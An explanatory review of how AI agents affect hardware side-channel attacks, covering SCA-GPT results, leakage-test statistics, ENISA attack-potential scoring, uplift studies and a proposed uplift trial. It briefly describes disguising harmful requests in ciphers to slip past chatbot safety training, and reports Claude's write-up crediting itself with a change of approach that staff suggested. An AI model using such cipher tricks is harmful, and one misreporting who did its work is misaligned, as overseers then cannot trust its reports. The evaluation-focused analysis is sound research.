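Good retrieval doesn't ensure a correct assessment, because the model still has to apply what it reads. An assessment can also be correct even if a search misses the relevant passage. If an assessment depended on three independent searches, all three would succeed only about 72% of the time, but SCA-GPT's reported success rates are much higher. The model may already have known some of the answers, or the tools may have made some searches unnecessary.

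### Ready-made tools and a complete assessment

SCA-GPT takes one instruction in ordinary language and runs a security assessment covering timing analysis, simple power analysis and differential power analysis. For each test it reports a verdict, the clause of the standard that applies and numbers a reader can check. The 13 datasets come from real smart cards, microcontrollers and reconfigurable chips, and cover six cryptographic algorithms.

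| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SCA-GPT with Qwen3.5 | 94.6% |
| SCA-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% |
| SCA-GPT with Kimi-K2.6 | 87.7% |
| Plain agent | 0.0% |

The percentages fit 123, 117 and 114 successes in 130 runs, which would be ten runs on each dataset. If so, the best and worst models differ by nine runs. One dataset that the best model could handle and the worst could not would account for the whole difference, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

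An assessment took 253 seconds on average, which almost certainly doesn't include measuring the device. Waligóra's equipment takes about a twentieth of a second per trace, so recording 20,000 traces at that speed would take almost 17 minutes. The time saved is therefore in the computer work done after someone has recorded usable traces.

### The leakage test behind the verdict

The assessments follow standards such as ISO/IEC 17825. The current edition, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), describes its approach as "push-button", meaning technically sound, repeatable and moderate in cost. It applies to products whose makers seek security level 3 or 4, the highest two of four levels. The procedure suits an agent well because its steps and limits are fixed.

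The central test for differential power analysis is the leakage test from the first section, which compares traces of one fixed message with traces of random messages. At each sample, the tester computes Welch's t, the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, as in the timing test for the password check.

Suppose that at one sample the averages are 120.3 and 120.0, and both standard deviations are 4. With 5,000 traces in each set, the standard error is √(16/5,000 + 16/5,000), or 0.08, and t is 0.3/0.08 = 3.75. With 50,000 traces in each set, the same leak gives a t of 11.9. With a threshold of 4.5, the device would pass the smaller test and fail the larger one.

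These sizes are realistic. Whitnall and Oswald analyzed the 2016 edition of the ISO/IEC standard, now withdrawn. By their reading, it called for 10,000 traces of each kind at level 3 and 100,000 at level 4, divided between two repetitions. A sample counts as leaking only if both repetitions cross the threshold in the same direction. In the example, a single level 3 repetition would exceed 4.5 about 23% of the time, so both would exceed it about 5% of the time.

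A tester can work out beforehand how many traces a given leak requires. Whitnall and Oswald give the formula

N = 4 · (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where N is the total for both sets and d is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, here 0.3/4 = 0.075. The value z₁ is the threshold and z₂ sets the chance of detecting the leak, with 1.645 corresponding to 95%. At a threshold of 4.5 this comes to about 27,000 traces, or 13,400 in each set, for one repetition.

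Lowering the threshold catches smaller leaks but also causes more false alarms. The threshold of 4.5 comes from the original proposal for this kind of test and implies a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 per comparison. According to Whitnall and Oswald, the 2016 edition allowed 5%, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1.96. For a chip with no leak, the chance that both repetitions exceed 1.96 in the same direction at a given sample is

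0.05 · 0.05 / 2 = 0.00125

which looks small. But over 1,000 independent samples, the chance that this happens at least once is about 71%. The full procedure also compares traces by the values of individual bits and bytes inside the cipher. For AES with a 128-bit key this adds up to 4,481 comparisons at every sample, so a perfectly secure chip would almost certainly fail under that rule.

A verdict in such a test therefore counts as correct if it follows the standard's rules on sample size, threshold and repetition. An agent can report the wrong result because it used the wrong rule, even if it applied that rule without error. Looking up the relevant clause in the standard helps prevent this mistake if the library holds the current edition.

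### Why a verdict is not a key

From the t of 11.9 in the example, an attacker can conclude that the power draw at one moment depends on the message, but not which byte causes the dependence or how the byte's value affects the power. To recover a key, the attacker still needs a leakage model, a ranking of key guesses and a check by encryption. Yaman's Edge TPU experiment is a practical case, as it measured leakage scores many times the threshold but recovered no weights.

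A device can also pass the standard's tests and still be vulnerable. The tests in the 2016 edition check each moment separately, so they can miss the combined leaks that second-order attacks use against masking. Whitnall and Oswald note that the standard did not include tests for such leaks. Profiled attacks also have a minor place in the newer edition. ISO/IEC's 2023 final draft puts one kind, template attacks, in an informational annex on emerging attacks.

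The test conditions also favor the tester. At both security levels, the 2016 edition assumed that the tester had a synchronization signal marking the start of each operation. An attacker with a finished product usually has to find such a signal first. At level 4, the tester could also align the traces and had up to 24 hours to record them for each test.

SCA-GPT's success rates therefore measure performance on a different task from a blind attack. An agent could get every verdict right without recovering a key byte, and many of them right without looking at the traces. If 12 of 13 datasets came from leaking devices, an agent that always answered "fail" would be right 92% of the time. Requiring numeric evidence guards against this only if someone checks the numbers.

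### What the plain agent lacked

The plain agent in the comparison uses ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Its score of exactly zero is surprising, because guessing pass or fail at random would be right about half the time on a single test. Either success required much more than one verdict, or the agent failed before it reached one.

Lack of knowledge about side channels is a poor explanation by itself for the plain agent's low score. Waligóra's much older models performed correlation power analysis with seven supplied functions and no worked examples, and a current model can write Welch's formula in a few lines of code. Other explanations seem more likely. The agent may have had no way to open the trace files. It may have had to cite clauses of a standard it could not read, since ISO and IEC sell the full text. Or success may have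 required every test in an assessment to be correct, with all the evidence in the right form. In each case, a little help might have raised the score considerably.

The abstract doesn't define success or list the plain agent's tools. The result would be much easier to interpret if the plain agent were also tested separately with SCA-GPT's tools but no library, and with the library and an ordinary programming environment. If the tools alone brought it to 85%, the library would matter little for this task. If neither the tools nor the library helped much alone, the benefit would come from combining them, or from the way SCA-GPT plans the assessment.

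Overlap between development and testing could also make the preparation look more effective than it is. The 155 documents may include papers that first described some of the 13 datasets, so a search could return the published result for the traces being tested. The researchers may also have adjusted their tools to work on those datasets. The abstract doesn't mention either possibility. Testing on recordings from new devices, made after the library and tools were final, would avoid both problems.

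Tools that check a model's claims probably remain useful as models improve, because a model with more knowledge proposes more ideas that still need testing. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, the work on phones, Gemini 3 Pro produced valid proposals at a higher rate than the older GPT-4o and Grok 3. It also produced the most proposals that failed the software's measurements because the readings barely differed between events. The researchers expected this because it made more attempts. They still describe hallucination as a fundamental challenge for the best models.

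### Reusing the preparation

Changing the model changed SCA-GPT's success rate by about seven percentage points. Removing the preparation lowered it by about 90 points, to the extent that the plain agent represents SCA-GPT without that preparation. Nearly all of the measured performance on this task therefore depended on work people had done beforehand, although the comparison doesn't show how much of that work was specialist knowledge and how much was ordinary programming.

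A beginner who obtains the finished system doesn't have to repeat the experts' preparation or understand most of what they put into it. Suppose experts spend 1,000 hours collecting documents and writing tools. If the system then performs 10,000 assessments, their work averages six minutes per assessment, and making another copy of the system takes no additional expert time.

Some forms of preparation are easier to reuse than others. Yaman's further training applied to only one model, so anyone who wanted the same benefit from a newer model would have to train it too and probably collect new ratings. Zhou and colleagues connected their library and tools to models from three developers. Trail of Bits has published its instructions and tools for finding timing leaks, and another website hosts a copy.

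An attacker would gain less from SCA-GPT than a testing laboratory would, because it produces test verdicts and doesn't recover keys. Some of the missing steps are easy to add. CPA code is short and widely available, and a program for testing candidate keys is simple to write if the attacker has a message and its encryption. It is harder to work out where to measure, which event to trigger on, and how the chip and software leak, because these depend on the product. Experts can prepare general advice on all three, and for a popular chip they could publish a working leakage model. But someone still has to make the first measurements on a product that nobody has studied.

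## How much human expertise is still needed

Laboratories that certify smart cards score how hard an attack is to carry out. The score, called attack potential, counts expertise alongside time, equipment and other factors. The laboratories can therefore use it to measure how much easier an attack would be if a language model supplied some of the expertise.

### How attack potential works

*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the European Union's version of the method. Evaluators score each attack in two phases, finding it and repeating it. The first phase covers all the work up to a demonstration on the product and ends with a script that describes every step. The second covers using the script on another copy of the product. The method assumes that a different attacker does this with full access to the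 script, which ENISA calls a worst case because rival criminals may not share what they know.

For each factor, the table gives the points for finding an attack, then the points for repeating it.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour: 0/0; under a day: 1/3; under a week: 2/4; under a month: 3/6; over a month: 5/8; over four months: 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman: 0/0; proficient: 2/2; expert: 5/4; experts in several fields: 7/6 |
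| Knowledge of the target | public: 0/0; restricted: 2/2; sensitive: 4/3; critical: 6/5; known to only a few individuals: 9/* |
| Access, in devices needed | under 10: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | none: 0/0; standard: 1/2; specialized: 3/4; bespoke: 5/6; several bespoke types: 7/8 |
| Practice devices with known secrets or open software | public or not needed: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 5; critical: 9 (finding only) |

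An asterisk means the attack is not practical, which automatically gives the product a High rating. Otherwise the evaluator adds up the points from both phases. A product whose easiest attack scores 15 or less gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High.

These values come from the February 2025 draft of version 2. ENISA's web page for the method, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists the final version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that now applies. Outside smart cards, *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), from the industry standards body GlobalPlatform, adopts the method for rating attacks on software.

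ENISA defines a proficient attacker as someone who can follow an existing procedure and make the adjustments that a manual describes. An expert also understands the principles behind an attack, and can implement a newly published one from a paper or devise a new one. If an attack requires several kinds of skill, evaluators normally count only the highest level.

The equipment rating depends mainly on price. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialized, and above that is bespoke. Online services also count as equipment, so a language-model subscription would presumably be standard. It would add nothing to the score of an attack that also needs a specialized instrument, because here too only the highest category normally counts.

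The method already allows for expertise becoming easier to obtain. Certification bodies set a date after which evaluators stop awarding points for the work of inventing a particular attack. If agents could reliably implement attacks from published papers, those bodies would have a reason to set earlier dates.

### One attack with and without an agent

In a hypothetical example, an expert needs more than a month to find a side-channel attack on a protected chip. The expert also needs some restricted documentation, between 10 and 30 chips, and an electromagnetic measuring station, which ENISA lists as specialized equipment. A proficient person can then repeat the attack on another chip within a week. Now suppose an agent reads the documentation, writes the analysis code and guides its user through each step.

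| Factor | Finding, no agent | Finding, with agent | Repeating, no agent | Repeating, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The combined score falls from 26 to 17, and the chip's rating drops two levels, from Moderate to Basic. The chip is unchanged, and the attacker still needs the same devices and instruments.

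This assumes that the agent can replace expertise at every stage. If placing the probe still takes an expert, the expertise scores stay at 5 and 2, because the highest level needed counts. The total is then 22, or Enhanced-Basic. If the attack is slow to repeat because of the time it takes to record the traces, the agent saves no time there either, and the total is 23.

Practice devices, which are chips with known keys, could matter as much as the agent. If the attack is profiled and the manufacturer guards these chips as sensitive, the score rises by five points, to 31 without the agent and 22 with it. Researchers in the published known-key tests already had such chips.

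The same method shows why attacks on training boards are weak evidence about certified products. A fair score for the attack on mbedTLS without an agent might be 8, because a proficient person can find it within a day and repeat it within an hour, using one cheap board. An agent that reduced the points for time and expertise to zero would lower the score to 3. Both scores are well below the 16 points needed for the lowest rating.

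### What people supplied in the agent studies

ENISA's distinction between finding an attack and repeating it also helps in judging the experiments with language models. An expert who prepares a bench and a toolkit has done much of the work of finding an attack, even if the model later performs every step. The following table shows what people and models each contributed in the six main studies.

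| Study | Target | Measurement setup | Method | Analysis tools | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waligóra | Waligóra chose the board and libraries; model wrote the test program | Waligóra built it; model ran it | Operator in one run, model in another | Supplied correlation routine | Toolkit that had the key |
| Zhou and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 | Researchers | Researchers supplied traces | Expert advice in the prompts | Model | Researchers, who knew the operations |
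| Yaman | Yaman | Yaman | Yaman's instructions, examples and ratings | Model wrote the code | Yaman |
| Zhou and colleagues, SCA-GPT | Researchers | Researchers supplied traces | Test standards and a document library | Researchers | Researchers scored the verdicts; no key recovery |
| Gurram and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers supplied the board; agent ran the measurements | Agent, according to the abstract | Not stated | Comparison with known internal state; no key check reported |
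| Gagnerot | eShard | eShard supplied traces | Published paper; filter from Gagnerot or the model | Model, on eShard's platform | Published key |

People chose the target in every study, and no study reports a model confirming a key that no one involved already knew. The models contributed most to analysis code and, in the two studies from 2026, possibly to the choice of method.

Gagnerot says he used only public information, but it was unusually complete. According to Vasselle, eShard published a notebook in 2023 that explains where the traces leak and how the shuffling works, and another that attacks the traces with several methods, including Scatter. It is unclear whether the model had read either one.

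### Three views of the expert's role

Waligóra concludes that non-experts can now carry out side-channel attacks on standard libraries. Gagnerot calls AI "a multiplicative factor" that still needs an expert to direct it. In the TechRadar article *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, a vice president of PQShield, which sells cryptographic designs, argues that AI will transform software testing but that its advantage in side-channel work is "more incremental than transformational".

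Gagnerot and the PQShield executive both have a commercial interest in their answers. eShard sells the platform that Gagnerot used, and he recommends "an AI platform designed for side channel" to readers who would need more than half a day for the same work. PQShield advertises protection against hardware attacks, so it benefits if customers believe that such attacks remain difficult and testing for them requires specialists. The companies are also partners, and eShard tested PQShield's protected version of ML-KEM and reported that its countermeasures worked. Both men may be right that experts remain necessary, but their opinions are not independent.

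Waligóra's claim fits the table if a non-expert is someone who repeats an attack after an expert has set up the bench and written the tools. His toolkit served as much of what ENISA calls the script. The claim fits less well if the non-expert has to start with a finished product, because most of the setup and tool-writing was done before the experiment began.

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) similarly claims that agents lower the "professional knowledge threshold" for side-channel attacks, and it calls Yaman's AgentSCA a pioneering example. But the table shows how much Yaman supplied himself, so his thesis only weakly supports the claim.

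Gagnerot's own experiment supports the first half of his view, since the model saved him a great deal of time. He says an expert is still needed partly because people understand office politics, market sentiment and long-term goals, and partly because someone must be legally responsible if a bridge collapses or a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis. These reasons are less convincing for attackers, who don't need that understanding or anyone to be legally responsible.

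Gagnerot's remaining reason is that AI often completes 80% of a task quickly and leaves the last 20% to human judgement. The results are consistent with this, since the mostly unsupervised overnight session improved nothing and the useful filter came from a session he was directing. But he never gave a beginner the same platform, so he can't tell whether the work needed an expert.

The PQShield executive argues that language models are good at connecting information across large amounts of text and code, whereas side-channel work depends on structured data, statistics and signal analysis. This is largely right about the statistical step, which was already short and easy to automate, but less persuasive about the rest of an attack. GPT-4o needed a hint about T-tables, a fact about source code, to attack decryption in mbedTLS. Most of the time saved by Gagnerot's model came from reading a difficult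 paper and turning it into a program. Both tasks draw on the ability to connect text and code. The executive also assumes that the structured data is available, although an attacker with a new product has to record it first.

Earlier attempts at automation give both sides some support. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023) reports that machine-learning attacks still required experts to adapt the neural network, and that most also needed manual preparation of the traces. It proposes a single network design meant to attack several algorithms fully automatically. Part of the expert's work was therefore already disappearing without language models, which makes the models' contribution look more incremental. But experts were clearly still needed, even though the field relied on structured statistics.

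An incremental gain can also matter. In the invented attack, the agent lowered the rating by two levels without touching the chip or providing an instrument. Nobody has measured whether agents save that much in real attacks. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, from May 2026, says the use of language models for side-channel discovery and analysis "has not been systematically studied".

### Novices who read code with a model

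The best comparison of novices and experts comes from a related skill, software reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a February 2026 security conference paper by Basque, Doria and colleagues, studied 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person analyzed two programs of similar difficulty, one with a language model and one without, in random order. The model could summarize functions, suggest names, identify known algorithms and answer questions.

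Two researchers scored each participant's written explanation from 0 to 8. The comprehension rate was this score divided by the time taken in minutes. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it, a rise of about 98% calculated from the unrounded rates. With the model's help, the novices' rate did not differ significantly from that of the experts, who gained little from the model.

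The paper also gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without the model, which would limit the improvement to about 36%. But this figure is probably an average over all the novices' sessions, because the score reported with it, 3.12, is almost exactly the average of their scores on the two programs, 3.79 and 2.46, which include the sessions with the model. The 98% figure therefore seems to use the right baseline.

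Even so, not every novice performed like an expert with the model. When Basque and colleagues ranked participants by their comprehension rate with the model, five of the top ten were novices, but so were nine of the bottom ten. The novices reported an average of two years' experience, against six for the experts, and the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used language models for this work. By ENISA's definitions, many of the novices would probably count as proficient rather than as laymen.

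A side-channel attacker often has to find the cipher in a device's software and work out how the programmer wrote it. The models were good at part of this. On 13 functions that implemented well-known algorithms, they chose a correct name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. One of the two test programs used AES. A novice with a model might therefore identify a library or lookup table that would otherwise take an expert to spot.

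The study provides no evidence about physical measurement. Participants read code and weren't allowed to run it, so they took no measurements. Everything they needed was in text that the model could also read. Someone who doubts a summary of a function can check it against the code, but a beginner with a flat trace has nothing similar to check an explanation against.

Wrong suggestions caused errors and delays even when participants could check them. Three people reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the model had suggested, and each spent far longer than average on the function in question. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, wrote in a summary that the model's suggestions led people to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions. The paper doesn't support this figure. It reports errors in 20 of 96 explanations, but half came from people who worked without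 a model.

The experiment ran in 2024 and 2025, and the help came mostly from single prompts to models such as GPT-4o. Current agents can examine a whole program on their own, so both groups might benefit more today.

### Skill and judgement

In a later case, an agent did most of the reverse engineering. *Cracking Firmware with Claude* describes how the security company Bishop Fox gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an encrypted software image for a network appliance and asked it to decrypt the image. The company also supplied the decrypted files of another version, which contained the material needed to find the key. Claude succeeded, reproducing work that a senior researcher had done by hand.

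Bishop Fox concludes that Claude had the skill of a senior researcher but needed as much supervision as a junior one. Claude wrote correct code for some unusual mathematics and understood a key-storage system that nobody had told it about. But when one approach kept failing, it carried on until the staff suggested a different one. It later got stuck on a technical detail, and a person asked the question that led to the answer.

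This is close to ENISA's distinction between experts and proficient attackers. An expert must have deep knowledge and be able to adapt a method to a new target. Claude clearly had knowledge, but at the hardest point people made the decision to adapt.

The account also shows how hard it is to assign credit afterwards. Bishop Fox describes two interventions but says elsewhere that there was "one human question along the way". Claude's write-up presents the change of approach as something Claude realized by itself. This is a reason to be cautious when Gurram and colleagues credit their agent with a change of method. Readers would need a complete log of prompts and actions to establish whose idea it was.

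Bishop Fox acknowledges that the task was easier than original research because its staff knew that a solution existed. They could confidently tell Claude to keep going, which nobody could do for an agent attacking a chip that might be secure. The company also sells AI-assisted security testing, so it has an interest in presenting the model as capable but most effective under expert supervision.

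Failure was also easy to recognize in this case, because a wrong key produced an error or meaningless data, yet Claude still spent too long on a failing approach. In a power attack, a bad choice of filter or leakage model may produce only a weak correlation, so the agent has less reason to try another approach. Newer models may be better at noticing that they are stuck, but this case is not evidence that they are.

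An agent's poor judgement matters less when it can easily test its ideas, as it can with a file of traces and a way to check candidate keys. At the bench, a person may have to move a probe or prepare another chip before the agent can try another idea, so each bad decision can waste human time.

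## How evaluations can measure uplift to attackers

Uplift is the improvement in success, time or cost that a person gains from an AI system over the best resources available without it. An evaluation can measure it by comparing people who have an agent with similar people who have only the internet. None of the side-channel experiments described so far made that comparison, so a successful attack in one of them doesn't show how much the agent contributed, because the same person might have succeeded without it.

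### Knowledge, autonomy and uplift

Uplift is how much a person gains from a model's help. Researchers test what a model knows by asking it questions, and what an agent can do alone by giving it a task and some tools, but neither result determines uplift. A model may know why a correlation is weak, but a beginner may not think to ask. An agent may recover a key by itself on a prepared bench and still add nothing for an expert who would have recovered it anyway. An agent that never completes an attack alone could help someone who is stuck on a single step.

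The simplest measure of uplift is a difference in the probability of success:

uplift = p(success with agent) − p(success with internet only)

If 10% of novices succeed with the internet and 40% succeed with an agent, the uplift is 30 percentage points, and the success rate is four times as high. An increase from 1% to 4% is also fourfold, but among 1,000 would-be attackers it adds only 30 successful ones, compared with 300 for the increase from 10% to 40%. A ratio of success rates therefore means little without the rates themselves.

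For people who would usually succeed without the agent, how long they take matters more than whether they succeed. The natural measure is the time they need without the agent divided by the time they need with it. In the following invented example, each person has 40 hours to recover a key.

| | Novices, internet | Novices, agent | Practitioners, internet | Practitioners, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
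| Success rate | 10% | 40% | 90% | 95% |
| Average hours, successful people only | 20 | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| Average hours, failures counted as 40 | 38 | 33.6 | 22 | 6.75 |

The practitioners' success rate rises by only 5 points, but they work 3.3 times as fast. Novices who succeed with the agent appear slower than those who succeed without it, because they include weaker participants who would have failed without the agent's help. Counting every failure as the full 40 hours removes this distortion and gives a ratio of 1.13. That ratio depends on the time limit, so a study should report it alongside the success rates.

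### What models know about side channels

*CESBench*, from September 2026, tests models' knowledge of cryptographic engineering. Of its 380 expert-written items, 80 concern side channels. The others cover fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it makes errors an attacker can use), implementation, countermeasures, evaluation and the integration of cryptography into devices.

| Task | Items | Best model | All 11 models |
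|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four answers | 209 | 98.6% | 93.3% |
| Judge a security claim and explain why | 67 | 58.8% | 47.2% |
| Diagnose an engineering problem | 63 | 88.4% | 70.6% |
| Write a program | 41 | 95.1% | 74.5% |

The overall score weights the four kinds of task equally. It ranged from 54.4% for Hunyuan-A13B to 83.6% for GLM-5.2, although the top five models were too close to rank. On the side-channel items alone, scores ranged from 47.1% to 85.5%. All six models from 2026 did better than all five older ones. The 11 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

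The models judged 88.5% of the security claims correctly, but always answering "false" would have scored 62.7%. Their explanations for the correct verdicts earned only 53.4% of the available marks. This weakness probably matters more to a laboratory that has to defend a verdict than to an attacker, who needs no explanation once a candidate key decrypts a message. Weak diagnosis would hinder attackers more, and the five leading models earned 75.1% of the marks for identifying a likely cause and a way to check it, compared with 87.3% for explaining a mechanism.

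The researchers did not validate any answers on hardware. They compiled the embedded programs for a small processor but ran the tests on an ordinary computer with a simulated hardware interface. The questions only describe devices, and the descriptions often include the results of work that an attacker would have to think of and carry out. For example, one item provides the correlations for trace sets of three sizes, along with the findings that the peak recurs in independent recordings and disappears when the labels are shuffled, so the model only has to interpret these checks.

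The test also understates what an agent could do, because the models had one attempt at each item and no tools. Of the 19 programs that crashed, 13 came from the six side-channel coding tasks, which process arrays of traces. An agent that could run its code would probably notice and fix many of these errors. The researchers have not yet tested people, so nobody knows how a practitioner's score would compare with 83.6%.

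### Tests on other kinds of target

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) is less relevant to hardware attacks than its title suggests, because the tested models received no timings, traces or other physical measurements. The researchers use "side-channel" to mean attempts to get a harmful request past a chatbot's safety training by disguising it, for example in a cipher. They encrypted or encoded 501 texts in nine ways and asked seven models to recover the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 98% of the texts in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and none of those in AES.

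The AES result provides no evidence about power analysis either, because nobody can decrypt text encrypted under a random 128-bit key without the key or some leakage from the device.

The models' near-zero scores on RSA don't even show that they would fail against the version in the test. That version uses a modulus of 3233 (53 · 61), which is too small to encrypt more than one character at a time, so every "e" becomes the same number, 1313. A person with enough ciphertext could recover the message by counting how often each number appears, and a current agent with a programming tool could probably do the same.

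Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) set much harder tasks in *CryptanalysisBench*. They gave agents the source code of real cryptographic designs and asked them to find mathematical attacks. Five models each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 designs that already had known practical attacks. Two models also independently found an attack that the researchers believe is new. It recovers the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a former candidate for a US encryption standard.

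This is strong evidence about what agents can do alone, but it concerns flaws in a cipher's design rather than leakage from a chip. The benchmark's method of hiding secrets would still suit a side-channel test. A separate program holds the secret values and answers only permitted queries. Once the agent submits its attack, the program runs the attack again with new random secrets, so an answer copied from the first run fails.

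SCAgent, the system described in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, finds side channels, but on phones. It found 39 system readings that leak information and that earlier research had not reported. Without using any previously known channels, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 95.0% accuracy and which of 100 websites was open with 90.1% accuracy.

With the known channels included, SCAgent was more accurate than the strongest earlier method by 4 percentage points on apps and 3 on websites, so an attacker who already had that method would gain little accuracy. SCAgent may help attackers more by finding new channels when Apple closes the old ones, but the researchers did not compare it with people searching for the same length of time. Because they excluded physical measurements, the result also provides little evidence about cryptographic hardware.

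### What frontier cyber tests cover

AI companies test their strongest models for dangerous cyber abilities before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The second condition could in principle include a physical attack on a chip, but the tests the announcement cites for this classification were on software.

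OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several of these tests. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and SEC-Bench Pro uses 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, another JavaScript engine. In ExploitGym, models must turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system.

Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra with OpenAI, ran a test that includes hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the FrontierCyber suite uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the hardest category. The published examples involve a database, a browser's JavaScript engine and the text messages on a mobile device. Irregular does not say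 how many challenges involved hardware, and it mentions no side-channel task. Hardware products can also be attacked entirely through their software, as the mobile device was.

None of these scores can substitute for a side-channel result. A more capable coding agent will probably write better analysis programs and find the cipher in a product's software faster. But these tests don't include the bench work of a power attack, and they don't require the agent to interpret ambiguous measurements, because an exploit either runs or fails.

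The biology section of the same system card shows how a company could test practical knowledge. OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures from their own lab work, add errors and describe how the experiment would then fail. In each of the resulting 156 questions, the model has to identify what went wrong. Astra scored 48.4%, while the 80th percentile of 12 human experts was 36.4%. For a similar test on side channels, practitioners could contribute unpublished recordings from failed measurements. This would still test only what the model knows, and a physical experiment in biology suggests that a model's knowledge doesn't always help the person who asks for it.

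### A laboratory trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that represent steps in making a virus. The main outcome was how many people completed three core tasks.

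Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because the actual rates were much lower, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. The detailed results favored the models more. In growing cells, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers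 tracked.

The result doesn't transfer to side-channel attacks, partly because the tasks differ. The participants had to perform every biological step themselves because a language model can't handle lab equipment. An agent connected to a training board leaves the person much less to do. An attacker also gets faster feedback, since testing a candidate key takes a fraction of a second, while participants who assembled DNA waited up to 24 hours to learn whether its sequence was correct.

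The models were also chatbots from mid-2025, and current agents can work for much longer without help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from the best models. Still, the null result is no reason to assume that agents would help more with electronics. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, possibly because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The same may be true of attaching a probe to a circuit board.

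### A trial for side-channel attacks

A trial of side-channel attacks could use much of the same design. The organizers would recruit novices and practitioners separately, because an agent may help one group succeed but only help the other work faster. Within each group, they would randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and an agent. Letting people choose would bias the result, since those who ask for an agent may already be better at using one.

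Both groups need the same oscilloscope, probes, computer and open-source analysis software. If the agent's toolkit alone contained a fast correlation routine, the trial would partly measure the value of that routine. The internet group should also have good tutorials but no language models. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in their internet group still reported using them occasionally.

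The trial should use devices for which nobody has published an attack, each holding a different random key that neither the participants nor the staff in the room know. Success would then mean recovering and confirming the key in a blind attack. A second device of the same type, with a new key, would show whether the participant can repeat the attack. Certifiers score finding and repeating an attack separately when they rate attack potential, so the trial could also report them separately.

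Including both protected and unprotected targets reduces the risk of an uninformative result. If everyone breaks an unprotected training board, or nobody breaks a masked chip, the groups with and without the agent will look the same however much it helps. On difficult targets, the organizers could still detect some of the difference by recording who reaches each stage: obtaining usable traces, finding the leak, ranking one key byte correctly and recovering the whole key.

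Every participant should have the same number of hours and the same limit on traces, and everyone in the agent group should have the same spending limit for the model. The spending limit can change the result considerably. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 did much better than the other models when it had enough computing time. The organizers should also decide in advance whether the agent may refuse requests. Testing a version without safeguards measures what the technology could do, while testing the public version measures what an ordinary user could get from it.

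The organizers would log every prompt, command and measurement, and any help from staff. If a technician tells a novice that a probe is loose, that help comes from neither the agent nor the internet. They would also record who proposed each change of method.

Evaluators could separate uplift from what the agent does alone by adding a group in which the agent makes all the decisions and a technician carries out its physical instructions without offering advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes a similar comparison on computer-based tasks, with experts, unaided novices, novices with models, and models alone. If the agent and technician succeeded 60% of the time and novices with the agent only 40%, the novices would be overruling advice that works or failing to use it.

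Researchers sometimes need fewer participants if each one works both with and without AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how people repair software vulnerabilities, alternates the two conditions across four tasks, with two groups doing them in opposite orders. This design suits practitioners better than novices, because a novice who watches an agent perform correlation power analysis on one device can then use the method on the next device without the agent, which would make the agent appear less useful.

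### How many people the trial needs

The number of participants depends on the two success rates that the trial should be able to distinguish. A standard formula for the size of each group is

n = ( z₁ · √(2 · p̄ · (1 − p̄)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₂ − p₁)²

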